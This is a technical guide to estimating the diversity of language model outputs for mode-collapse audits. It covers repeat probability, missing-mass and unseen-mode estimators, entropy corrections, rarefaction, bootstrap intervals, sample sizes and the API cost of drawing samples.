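Random selection would waste much of this effort, because most pairs in a concentrated sample are obvious matches. The auditor can instead take 150 pairs that the method grouped together and 150 that it separated, and weight the results afterwards. Suppose the method puts 80% of all pairs in the same mode. People find that three of the 150 grouped pairs (2%) are false merges and that 30 of the 150 separated pairs (20%) are false splits. Then:

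- True matches make up 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 82.4% of all pairs.
- The false-split rate, the share of true matches that the method separates, is 0.04 / 0.824, or 4.9%.
- The false-merge rate, the share of truly different pairs that it groups together, is 0.016 / 0.176, or 9.1%.

The first figure is also a corrected estimate of the repeat probability. The check should use the final groups rather than the judge's labels for individual pairs, because clustering adds further errors.

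An overall accuracy figure can't replace the false-split and false-merge rates. A judge might be right on 79 of 100 test pairs, half of which are true matches. If all 21 errors are false splits, the judge misses 42% of matches, and a true repeat probability of 0.867 is measured as 0.50. If they are all false merges, it is measured as 0.92. The rates may also differ between models, because longer responses contain more details that can cause a false split. An auditor comparing two models should label pairs from each, or a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in variety.

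A few hundred labels are too few to rule out rare errors. If people found no false merges among 150 grouped pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Small groups are especially vulnerable to these errors, so someone should read every singleton and compare it with the larger modes. In the sample of 100 with ten false splits, that would mean reading only 11 responses.

Finally, the auditor should recompute the result under a stricter and a looser rule. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried looser rules on three of their tasks. For the Python problems, they counted two divisors that multiply to the same number, such as 3 and 5 for 15, as one answer. Under the original rule, their diversity-preserving training added an average of 0.431 distinct correct modes per eight draws at one difficulty level and 0.419 at a harder one. Under the looser rule, these gains fell to 0.075 and zero,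 though with a more neutral prompt they remained at 0.556 and 0.500. Most of the effects on other tasks persisted, so the finding of greater variety depends far more on the mode rule for Python than for the other tasks.

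## Estimating diversity from a limited sample

A sample can't contain more modes than the model can produce and usually contains fewer, so counting the modes in a sample usually understates the model's variety. Entropy calculated from a sample is also too low on average, because the calculation assigns unseen modes zero probability and distributes their share among the observed modes.

The correctly grouped sample from the previous section shows the size of these errors. It has 100 draws from the concentrated five-mode model: 94 in A, three in B, two in C, one in D and none in E. This result is typical, since samples of 100 draws from that model miss E 56% of the time and contain 3.98 modes on average. The table compares plug-in estimates, which treat the sample's shares as the true probabilities, with the corrected estimates explained below.

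| Quantity | Plug-in estimate | Corrected estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat probability | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.867 |
| Effective number of modes, order 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Missing mass | 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Number of modes | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Effective number of modes, order 1 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

### The repeat probability

The plug-in repeat probability is the sum of the squared shares. It is too high on average because it also pairs each draw with itself, which always counts as a match. The unbiased estimator uses only pairs of different draws. If nᵢ of the n draws fall in mode i, it is

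Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The numerator is 94 × 93 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0, or 8,750, and the denominator is 100 × 99, or 9,900. Their ratio is 0.884, and its inverse is 1.13 effective modes.

The correction hardly matters with 100 draws, but it does with eight. For a model with the reference proportions, the plug-in estimate from eight draws averages 0.366, although the true repeat probability is 0.275. An auditor would conclude the model has about 2.7 effective modes instead of 3.6.

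d'Aliberti and colleagues apply the same formula to correct responses and trace the underlying index to a 1949 paper by Simpson. The estimator is unbiased at any sample size from two upwards, provided that the draws are independent and the distribution doesn't change. In their tests of small open models, going from eight to 32 draws per problem changed pairwise diversity by at most 0.010.

Being unbiased doesn't make a single estimate precise. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is roughly

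2 × √{[Σp³ − (Σp²)²] / n}

The standard error is 0.046 for this model and 100 draws, so the estimate of 0.884 is well within one standard error of the truth. The inverse of the estimated repeat probability is biased, and it is infinite if no two draws match. With only a few draws per prompt, it is safer to report the repeat probability itself.

### Missing mass and the number of modes

The missing mass is the chance that the next draw comes from a mode not yet seen. The estimate used in the previous section, the number of singletons (f₁) divided by n, is called the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing.

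It works because, when one draw is removed from the sample, its mode is missing from the other 99 only if the draw is a singleton. The share of singletons, here 1 in 100, is therefore the share of draws whose mode would have been new to the rest of the sample.

This reasoning is exact for samples of 99 draws and slightly off for samples of 100. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a proof that the bias is at most 1/n. In the example, the estimate averages 0.0108 over repeated samples, and the missing mass averages 0.0106. This sample happens to include B, C and D, so its missing mass is only E's probability, 0.006.

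The estimate is least useful at its extremes. With no singletons it is zero, even if the sample has missed some modes. In about a quarter of samples of 100 from this model, there are no singletons but at least one mode is missing. If every draw is a singleton, the estimate is one, which can't be right because the observed modes must have some probability.

Estimating how many modes a sample has missed is harder than estimating their total probability, because a total of 1% could come from one mode or a thousand. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), in *Estimating the Number of Species*, reviewed more than 120 references and found the problem "quite resistant to statistical solution", because a large number of very small classes can always remain unobserved.

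Chao1, which Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates a minimum instead. With f₂ as the number of modes seen exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen modes is

f₁² / (2f₂)

The sample has one singleton and one mode seen twice, so the estimate is 0.5 unseen modes and 4.5 in total.

The formula follows from the probabilities that a rare mode appears zero times, once or twice in the sample. If the mode's expected count is λ, these are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each over all modes gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen modes), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected f₁ is at most twice the product of the expected f₀ and f₂. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the expected f₀, which is exact only if the rare modes are equally likely. In the example, the expected f₁ and f₂ are 1.08 and 0.81, so the bound is 0.72 unseen modes,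 while the true average is 1.02.

*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, therefore describes the result as the minimum expected number of unseen species. The true number can be much higher. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) work through an example with 15 responses from a language model to a question about oil-producing allies of the United States. The responses form six groups, of sizes 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Chao1 estimates 2.25 unseen answers, but the example assumes 21, each with a probability of 0.01. The paper says that Chao1 overshoots, but it compares the 2.25, an estimate of all unseen answers, with the 1.03 new answers expected in just five more draws.

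The bound holds for averages, so a single estimate can still be higher than the true number of modes, especially if the sample contains false splits. When no mode has appeared exactly twice, the formula divides by zero. Spangher and colleagues use a variant that avoids this:

f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)]

The variant estimates zero unseen modes for the worked sample, so the table of faulty groupings in the previous section listed a total of 4. Auditors should state which form they use. If ten draws are all different, the variant estimates 55 modes whether the model has 20 or 20,000.

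A related formula, Good–Toulmin, estimates how many new modes will appear in a further t × n draws:

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

For 50 more draws, the formula gives 0.375 new modes in the example, compared with a true expected value of 0.25. Vipulanandan and colleagues warn that the estimate can become unstable once t is greater than 1. For 200 more draws (t = 2), the 94 responses in A contribute a term of −2⁹⁴, and the formula gives about −2 × 10²⁸ new modes.

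### Correcting the entropy

The plug-in entropy of the sample is 0.288, against a true value of 0.338. Chao and Shen published a correction in 2003 that makes two adjustments. First, it multiplies each observed share by the estimated sample coverage, C = 1 − f₁/n, so that the observed modes no longer account for all the probability. Then it gives extra weight to rare modes, to make up for similar modes that the sample missed. If p̂ᵢ is the share of mode i in the sample, the estimate is

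−Σ C p̂ᵢ log(C p̂ᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C p̂ᵢ)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance that a mode with probability C p̂ᵢ appears at least once in n draws. D's adjusted share is 0.0099, and a mode that rare appears in 63% of samples of 100 draws. Dividing by 0.63 multiplies D's contribution by about 1.6, which accounts for equally rare modes that the sample missed. A is almost certain to appear, so its contribution barely changes.

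The sum is 0.339, or 1.40 effective modes, which is almost exactly the true value, partly by luck. If the 100 draws had split 94, 4 and 2, with D and E both missing, there would have been no singletons, the estimated coverage C would have been 1, and the result would have been 1.32 effective modes. If every draw is a singleton, C is zero and the formula is undefined, because each term is zero divided by zero.

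### Estimators for small samples of model output

Researchers who use variation between responses to detect a model's errors often draw only about ten responses per question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator, designed for samples of this size, of the number of different meanings a model can produce for a prompt. This number, the semantic alphabet size, equals the number of modes if the mode rule groups responses by meaning.

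The hybrid estimator starts with two estimates of the total number of modes. The first divides the number of modes seen by the Good–Turing coverage, which gives 4/0.99, or 4.04, in the worked sample. The second uses a small language model to estimate the probability that each response entails each other response. A calculation with eigenvalues turns these probabilities into a number of groups, which need not be a whole number because responses can partly overlap in meaning. The hybrid estimator takes the larger of the two estimates, or the second if every draw is a singleton. It then replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula with the number of modes seen divided by the estimated total.

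McCabe and colleagues tested this on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They compared estimates from ten responses with an entropy calculated from 100 responses and their probabilities. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

| Model and questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge (HotpotQA) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
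| Mistral-7B, biomedical (BioASQ) | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The benchmark of 100 responses is itself probably too low for prompts with many answers, since McCabe and colleagues found that estimates of this kind of entropy are also too low when samples are small.

The hybrid's substitution for coverage is a weakness in audits of mode collapse, because the share of modes seen equals the share of probability seen only if all modes are equally likely. If the hybrid correctly estimated five modes from the worked sample, it would set the coverage to 4/5, although the four observed modes have 99.4% of the probability. The formula would then give 1.59 effective modes, which is further from the true 1.40 than the uncorrected 1.33, so the entropy estimate would get worse even with the correct number of modes. McCabe and colleagues saw the hybrid overshoot for one model, Gemma-3-12B, on one question set,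 which they attribute to three questions on which the model's entropy was close to zero.

SENECA, the estimator in McCabe and Huang's paper, keeps coverage as a share of probability but doesn't rely on singletons to estimate it. It starts from a guess, m, for the missing mass. It multiplies the observed shares by 1 − m and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen modes, v. These probabilities imply an average missing mass for samples of size n, and the method looks for the value of m at which the implied figure equals the guess:

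m = Σ (1 − m) p̂ᵢ [1 − (1 − m) p̂ᵢ]ⁿ + m(1 − m/v)ⁿ

With one unseen mode, SENECA gives a missing mass of m = 0.011 for the worked sample. Using 1 − m as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula gives 1.41 effective modes. SENECA's advantage over Good–Turing is clearer for the sample without singletons, which has counts of 94, 4 and 2. The true missing mass is 1.7%. Good–Turing gives zero, and SENECA, again with one unseen mode, gives 0.7%.

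McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 simulated distributions, using 1,000 samples of ten draws from each. When there were more modes than draws, SENECA had the lowest average error in all eight families of distributions. For equally likely modes, its typical error in entropy was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 1.39 for the plug-in estimate. An error of 0.49 is still large, since it corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in the effective number of modes.

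SENECA's advantage over Chao–Shen almost disappeared for the steepest family of distributions tested, in which the probability of the kth most common mode is proportional to 1/k^1.5. The errors were 0.56 for SENECA and 0.57 for Chao–Shen. A collapsed model resembles this family more than it resembles a uniform distribution, so an auditor should expect little gain from using SENECA.

SENECA also ranked first overall in tests on 58 collections of tropical insects. With real model responses, McCabe and Huang tested how well each estimator identified wrong answers, not how accurately it measured entropy. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators differed by at most about 0.0006 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results give an auditor little reason to prefer SENECA to Chao–Shen.

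Vipulanandan and colleagues instead adjust the Good–Turing estimate, moving it towards 0.5 when singletons make up much of the sample. In their example of 15 responses, the adjustment raises the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204, slightly closer to the assumed value of 0.210. In the worked sample, it would move the estimate of 0.010 further from the true value of 0.006. It also leaves estimates of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged, although Good–Turing fails most clearly in those cases.

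No correction can recover variety from a sample whose outputs all fall in one mode. Ten draws from the concentrated model all fall in A 49% of the time. When that happens, Good–Turing, Chao1, Chao–Shen and SENECA all indicate a single mode with nothing missing.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Taking the same number of draws from two models can hide much of the difference in their diversity. Suppose one model has ten equally likely modes and another has 100. Fifty draws from each would find 9.95 and 39.5 modes on average, a ratio of about four to one instead of ten to one, because 50 draws are enough to find nearly all of the first model's modes but fewer than half of the second's.

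Ecologists avoid this by comparing samples at equal coverage. The first model needs about five draws to reach 39.5% coverage, and that many draws show 3.95 modes on average. Comparing 39.5 modes with 3.95 gives the true ratio. Rarefaction means reducing a larger sample to make it comparable with a smaller one. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) credits Sanders with the original version, which plots the number of species found in subsamples of decreasing size.

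Wright and colleagues rarefy by coverage when they compare models, estimating it with a formula that Chao and Jost published in 2012:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the coverage of each model's sample on a topic.
2. Find the lowest coverage among the models.
3. Reduce every other sample at random until its coverage falls to that level.
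4. Calculate the effective number of modes, at order 1, from the reduced samples.

In the worked sample, f₁ and f₂ are both 1, so the coverage is 1 − 0.01 × 99/101, or 0.990. Suppose the auditor also has 100 draws from a model with the reference proportions, which split 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. That sample has no singletons, so its estimated coverage is 1, and the auditor reduces it to match the coverage of the worked sample. Random subsets of 35 draws have an average coverage of about 0.990, and their effective number of modes averages about 4.0, down from 4.12 in the full sample. The auditor compares the 4.0 with 1.33 for the concentrated model.

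Rarefaction changes little here because both samples are nearly complete. The less varied model has the lower coverage, the opposite of the example Wright and colleagues use to explain the method. Its rare modes are so improbable that 100 draws often miss some of them. An auditor therefore can't assume that the more varied model needs more draws, and has to estimate each sample's coverage.

The method can also discard a lot of data, because it reduces every other sample to the coverage of the least complete one. If every draw from one model is a singleton, its estimated coverage is zero and no comparison is possible. Wright and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because their web search baseline often had lower coverage than any model. They left the search results at that lower coverage, so their figure for the diversity of search is a lower bound.

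Equal sample sizes are still appropriate when the question is about a fixed number of responses, such as how many different ideas a user gets from ten requests. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) similarly rarefies by the number of responses to see how quickly each prompting method accumulates variety. The repeat probability needs no rarefaction, because its unbiased estimator has the same average at every sample size.

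### Confidence intervals

An audit usually covers many prompts, and the variation between prompts is often much larger than the random error within each one. Suppose an auditor takes 40 draws for each of 20 prompts. On ten prompts the model has the reference distribution, with a repeat probability of 0.275, and on the other ten it has the concentrated distribution, with a repeat probability of 0.867. The average repeat probability is 0.571.

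For the average over those 20 prompts, the randomness of the 800 draws alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.60. But auditors normally use prompts to represent a larger class, such as requests for story ideas, and a different 20 might have included 13 concentrated ones. Allowing for the choice of prompts widens the interval to about 0.44 to 0.70.

The usual way to calculate the wider interval is a bootstrap over prompts. A program draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their repeat probabilities. It repeats this several thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. d'Aliberti and colleagues resample problems this way for their curves of how many modes GPT-5.6 Sol reaches, and Wright and colleagues resample their 155 topics.

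Resampling should keep each prompt's draws together. Resampling individual draws as well would sometimes pick the same response twice and count the copies as a match, so eight different responses would appear to have a repeat probability of 1/8 instead of zero.

Diversity should also be estimated for each prompt before averaging across prompts. d'Aliberti and colleagues give every eligible prompt equal weight instead of pooling all pairs of correct responses, because easy prompts produce more of these pairs and would dominate the result. They omit averages based on fewer than five prompts and mark those based on five to 29 as less reliable.

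Wright and colleagues extracted 70 million claims from 1.7 million responses, or about 41 per response. The number of claims can be misleading because claims in the same response are not independent. A model that has begun to describe one event will probably add related facts. Resampling whole topics accounts for this dependence in the confidence intervals, but the coverage formula still treats each claim as an independent draw.

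If an audit includes related prompts, such as five paraphrases of each question, the auditor should resample questions and keep each question's paraphrases together. To compare two models on the same prompts, the auditor should calculate the difference for each prompt and resample those differences, which removes the variation across prompts that both models share.

A confidence interval reflects only the variation that the resampling reproduces, so it doesn't account for errors in the mode rule or bias in the estimator. For example, an interval around a Chao1 estimate shows the uncertainty in a lower bound on the number of modes, and the true number may be much higher.

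## How many samples an audit needs

An audit can need from a few dozen draws to several hundred thousand, depending on what it has to establish. A few dozen can show that a fairly common answer still occurs, and a few hundred can measure how often answers repeat. Without further assumptions, no sample is large enough to establish the total number of answers a model can give. The calculations below assume that the draws are independent, that the service doesn't change and that the mode rule makes no errors.

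### Finding a particular mode

A draw misses a mode of probability p with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the mode at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For rare modes, this is about 3/p. The table applies the formula to the five-mode example, before concentration and after a reward gap of 3β.

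| Mode | Draws needed before | Draws needed after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 11 | 102 |
| C | 14 | 128 |
| D | 29 | 258 |
| E | 59 | 516 |

With a reward gap of 10β, finding E would take about 528,000 draws.

Each figure is for one mode, named in advance, on one prompt. Seeing all five modes takes only slightly more draws than seeing E (60 before concentration and 524 after), because E is by far the hardest to find. The difference is larger when many modes are equally rare. If a model has 100 equally likely modes, 299 draws will probably include any particular one, but seeing all 100 takes roughly 750. Testing more prompts also increases the draws needed on each. An auditor who takes 59 draws on each of 100 prompts like the reference example should expect to miss E on about five of them, and would need 148 draws per prompt for a 95% chance of missing it on none.

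By the same formula, if mode E never appears in 100 draws, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 3%. E has then become rarer than its reference probability of 5%, but the model could still produce it in 2% of draws. This conclusion holds only if the auditor chose E before sampling, because some rare mode will often be missing by chance.

### Measuring the repeat probability

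The share of pairs of draws that match is an unbiased estimate of the repeat probability. A sample of 100 draws has 4,950 pairs, but they provide much less information than 4,950 independent comparisons would, because each draw appears in 99 pairs.

Let S be the repeat probability, Σp², and let T be Σp³, the chance that three draws all fall in the same mode. The variance of the estimate (its squared standard error) comes from comparing pairs with each other:

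- Pairs with no draw in common are independent and add nothing beyond their own variances.
- Two pairs that share one draw both match only if all three draws match, so their covariance is T − S².
- A single pair matches with probability S, so its own variance is S − S².

Counting how often each case occurs gives

variance = [4(n − 2)(T − S²) + 2(S − S²)] / [n(n − 1)]

For the concentrated model, S is 0.867 and T is 0.806, so T − S² is 0.053 and S − S² is 0.115. The standard error is 0.046 with 100 draws and 0.164 with eight. An auditor needs about 330 draws to estimate this model's repeat probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

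Other distributions need more or fewer samples. With ten equally likely modes, T equals S², so the first term is zero and 100 draws give a standard error of 0.004. If a model gives one answer 75% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself, 100 draws give a standard error of 0.065, which is a sensible planning figure for an auditor with no pilot data.

Comparing two models takes more draws than measuring one because both estimates contain error. An auditor needs about 1,340 draws from each model on one prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two highly concentrated models, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the difference is the same on every prompt, the auditor could instead take about 14 draws from each model on each of 100 prompts.

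### Many prompts or many draws

Averaging over k similar prompts divides the variance by k. With eight draws on each of 100 prompts like the concentrated example, the standard error is 0.164/10, or 0.016. Putting all 800 draws on one prompt also gives 0.016. The two designs are therefore equally good at reducing sampling noise, which is the only source of error these figures include.

They differ greatly when the prompts represent a larger class. Suppose half of that class has the reference distribution and half has the concentrated one, as in the earlier example of 20 prompts. Repeat probabilities then vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.296, and more draws per prompt cannot reduce this variation. The next table shows different ways to divide 800 draws among prompts.

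| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Standard error, sampling noise only | Standard error, including the choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.013 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.013 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

Two draws per prompt give the most precise average, even though they give almost no information about any single prompt. Because the estimator is unbiased, the errors on individual prompts tend to cancel when averaged.

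Entropy calculated directly from a sample is too low on average, and averaging over 10,000 prompts would make the estimate very precise without correcting this bias. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reviews the classical result that the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n), where r is the number of modes and n is the number of draws per prompt. For the reference distribution and eight draws, the formula gives 0.25. The exact shortfall is 0.28, so the average estimate is 1.14 instead of 1.42, or 3.1 effective modes instead of 4.1. Reducing the bias to 0.02 takes about 100 draws on every prompt. Corrections such as Chao–Shen reduce the number of draws needed but don't make the estimate unbiased.

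In practice, two draws per prompt are rarely the best choice, because someone has to write each new prompt, decide what counts as the same answer and check the sorting. If that work costs as much as 50 draws, the most efficient design in this example uses ten draws per prompt.

An auditor who wants to report that one prompt nearly always gets the same answer should take several hundred draws on that prompt, however many others the audit includes. With only eight draws, the concentrated model's answers all fall in A 56% of the time, and the estimated repeat probability is then exactly 1. A common compromise would be to take ten draws on every prompt, then a fresh, larger sample on a few. The auditor can choose those few because their first results were extreme, but only if the final estimate leaves out the first draws.

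### Bounding the missing mass

It is harder to choose a sample size for estimating the missing mass, because the missing mass depends on the sample as well as on the model. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) proved that, with n draws from the least favourable distribution, the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, ignoring terms that shrink faster than 1/n. With 100 draws, the square root of this error is about 0.08, so in the worst case the estimate is typically off by about eight percentage points.

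Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 0.25/n, which limits how much a better estimator could improve on Good–Turing. At 100 draws, this bound corresponds to a typical error of five percentage points. To guarantee a typical error of one point, Good–Turing needs about 6,100 draws, and no estimator could do it with many fewer than 2,500.

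These guarantees cover distributions quite unlike a collapsed model's. In *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, Skorski (2021) proved that the exact constant is 0.608 and identified the worst case, which for 100 draws is a model with about 117 equally likely modes. If the auditor knows that at most 20 modes are possible, the constant falls to about 0.16 and the typical worst-case error falls to four points.

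For a particular model, the mean squared error is approximately

[2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)] / n

where f₁ and f₂ are the expected numbers of modes seen once and twice. For the concentrated model and 100 draws, the typical error is 1.6 percentage points. This sounds small, but the missing mass itself averages only 1.1%. The sample can show that unseen answers are rare, not whether their total probability is 0.5% or 2%. Substituting the counts from a real sample gives a rough error estimate, except when both are zero and the formula misleadingly returns zero.

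A small average error also doesn't guarantee a small error in any one sample. Rajaraman and colleagues quote an earlier bound on the error that holds with any chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is 5.3 for 100 draws, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. It is still 0.105 for a million draws.

A second sample gives a much more useful bound. The auditor lists the modes found in the first 100 draws and then takes 299 more. Each new draw has a fixed chance of falling outside the list, equal to the missing mass of the first sample. If none of the 299 falls outside it, the missing mass is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. If a few do, the auditor can use an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. The auditor must fix the rule for assigning responses to modes before drawing the second sample, because stretching an old mode to include a new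 response would invalidate the result.

### Why counting all the modes is so hard

A model that always gives the same answer has one mode, while a model that gives that answer 99.9% of the time and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over a million others has 1,000,001. A sample of 100 draws from the second model contains only the common answer with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. When that happens, it is identical to a sample of 100 from the first model, so any method of estimating the number of modes must return the same figure for both.

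About 3,000 draws would probably expose this second model, but a third model that spread 0.001% of its probability over a million answers would usually go undetected. An auditor therefore can't use a sample to put an upper limit on the number of modes without assuming that every mode has at least some minimum probability.

An audit can need many samples even if every mode has a probability of at least 1/k, which means there are at most k modes. Valiant and Valiant proved in *Estimating the Unseen* (2011) that estimating the number of modes to within a fixed fraction of k takes a number of draws proportional to k/log k. Estimating the entropy to within a fixed amount takes the same order of draws, but requires only that the model have at most k modes. Wu and Yang later worked out how both sample sizes depend on the desired accuracy.

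The ratio k/log k is about 145 for k = 1,000 and about 72,000 for k = 1,000,000. To get a sample size, the ratio has to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Even without the constant, it shows how the number of samples grows with k and how little a better method can reduce it. Calculating entropy directly from the sample takes a number of draws proportional to k, so at k = 1,000 the best possible method needs about one-seventh as many draws, up to constant factors.

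Both results also concern the hardest distribution that meets the conditions. The bounds matter for stories, slogans and advice, where nobody knows whether k is 50 or 50,000, but not for a task with five known answers. The two models above have nearly the same repeat probability (1 and 0.998), and their effective numbers of modes at order 1 differ by no more than about 2%. This is one reason to prefer those two measures for open-ended prompts.

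Predicting how many new modes a moderately larger sample would contain is easier than counting all modes. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses the Good–Toulmin formula for predictions up to a doubling of the sample. When the formula uses n draws to predict the new modes in a further r × n, its worst-case mean squared error is r(r + 1)n, and no method can get below rn. An auditor who uses 100 draws to predict the next 100 could therefore be wrong by about 14 modes with Good–Toulmin, and by at least ten with any method.

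The errors for the concentrated model are smaller but still large relative to the true number of new modes. Another 100 draws from this model contain 0.6 new modes on average, and Good–Toulmin is typically off by 2.1. In the worked sample, with counts of 94, 3, 2 and 1, the formula predicts 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 new modes. If A had appeared 95 times instead of 94, the last sign would have flipped and the prediction would have been 2, although one more response in A is no evidence about unseen answers.

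The formula is unstable beyond a doubling of the sample, so auditors who extrapolate further need smoothed versions of it. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proposed these and proved how far they can extrapolate. As Eriksson summarises their result, a suitably scaled error can't shrink faster than n^(−c/r) for some constant c, where n is the number of draws and r is the size of the extrapolation relative to the sample. If r is proportional to log n, this bound stays constant however large the sample becomes, so reliable prediction is possible only when r grows more slowly than log n. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises log n from 4.6 to 6.9, so ten times as much data raises the limit on r by only about half.

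Some methods go further by assuming a distribution for the probabilities of rare modes. Eriksson studies one that assumes a power law, in which the number of modes with a probability above x grows in proportion to x^(−α) as x gets smaller. With D modes seen so far, the predicted number of new ones is D[(1 + r)^α − 1], where f₁/D estimates α. For the worked sample, this estimate is 1/4, and the method predicts 3.3 new modes in the next 1,000 draws, although only one remains unseen. The prediction fails because a five-mode model has no power-law tail, which the auditor could not have learned from the 100 draws.

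Eriksson proves that the same error rates hold when each observation is a set of limited size. This covers prompts that ask for several answers at once, but the auditor must then count each response, not each answer within it, as an independent draw.

### How the Vendi score grows with the sample

The Vendi score doesn't require counting modes, but it still needs large samples because it can't exceed the number of responses. If the similarity function gives nearly zero for every pair of responses, 100 draws score almost 100 and 20,000 draws score almost 20,000.

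Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. This is because a sample's similarity structure is the average of the structures of its smaller subsamples, and the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Ordinary entropy is too low in small samples for the same reason.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that whether the score settles at a practical sample size depends on the similarity function. With cosine similarity, the number of non-zero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. On ImageNet photographs embedded in 768 dimensions, the score had almost levelled off by 5,000 samples. A Gaussian similarity, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance between two embeddings, has no such limit. On the same photographs, the score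 was still rising substantially at 20,000 samples, which is about the most a standard computer can handle because the calculation time grows with the cube of the sample size. The two similarity functions differed in the same way on 400,000 paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries.

Ospanov and Farnia conclude that, with cosine similarity, a sample size proportional to the number of dimensions is enough. Their experiments support this better than their theorem does. At 95% confidence, with 768 dimensions and 5,000 samples, the theorem's bound allows an error of about 22 in the logarithm of the score, although that logarithm can't exceed 6.6. The bound falls to 0.1 only after more than a billion samples. The theorem shows that the score eventually converges, but the evidence that 5,000 samples are enough comes from the experiments' plots of score against sample size. Those plots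 describe varied collections, and the score for repeated answers to one prompt may level off sooner, so an auditor should make the same plot for the responses being audited.

They also propose a truncated score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the rest equally among them. The sample size it needs is proportional to t for any similarity function. In the experiments t was 10,000, far more than the number of draws in a typical audit. A much smaller t would let the score converge with fewer draws, but would cap the score at that smaller value.

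The order 2 version, which uses the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is more practical. Ospanov and Farnia prove that its error shrinks at about 1/√n for every similarity function. As the sample grows, the score approaches the inverse of the average squared similarity between two independent draws. An auditor can estimate that average without bias from pairs of different draws, as with the repeat probability, and so can spread the budget over many prompts. On the original score, the same model may get 12 from 50 draws and 15 from 500, so anyone who reports it should use the same number of draws for every model and state that number.

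### What the draws cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A draw with 50 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including thinking, costs about two cents, so most single questions are cheap.

| Question | Draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a named mode with a probability of 5% appear on one prompt? | 59 | $1.20 |
| Does one with a probability of 0.58% appear? | 516 | $10.53 |
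| What is a concentrated prompt's repeat probability, to within 0.05? | 330 | $6.73 |
| What is the average repeat probability over 100 prompts, with eight draws each? | 800 | $16.32 |
| After 100 draws, is the missing mass below 1%? | 399 | $8.14 |
| What is the missing mass, with a typical error of one point in the worst case? | 6,100 | $124 |

An audit that looks for rare modes on many prompts costs more. With 100 prompts and 100 draws on each, the auditor sends 10,000 requests and pays $4 for input and $200 for output. With 512 draws on each, the number d'Aliberti and colleagues took for some of their puzzles, the total is $1,044. If every prompt resembled the concentrated example, the auditor would find E on about 44% of prompts with 100 draws and about 95% with 512.

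Output accounts for 98% of both bills, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much the model thinks. At 3,000 output tokens per response, the two designs would cost about $1,200 and $6,160. Asking the model to think less may not help, since Anthropic reports that such instructions didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Lowering the effort level would save money, but the audit would then measure a different setting. The auditor can first sample a few responses to each prompt and budget from their average length.

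Sorting responses into groups can cost more than generating them. Comparing every pair of responses to a prompt takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 draws and 130,816 for 512. If a judge model reads 1,000 tokens per comparison, the input for 100 prompts would cost about $50 at 100 draws per prompt and $1,310 at 512, even with Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens. Labelling each response once, or comparing it with one member of each group, avoids most of this expense.

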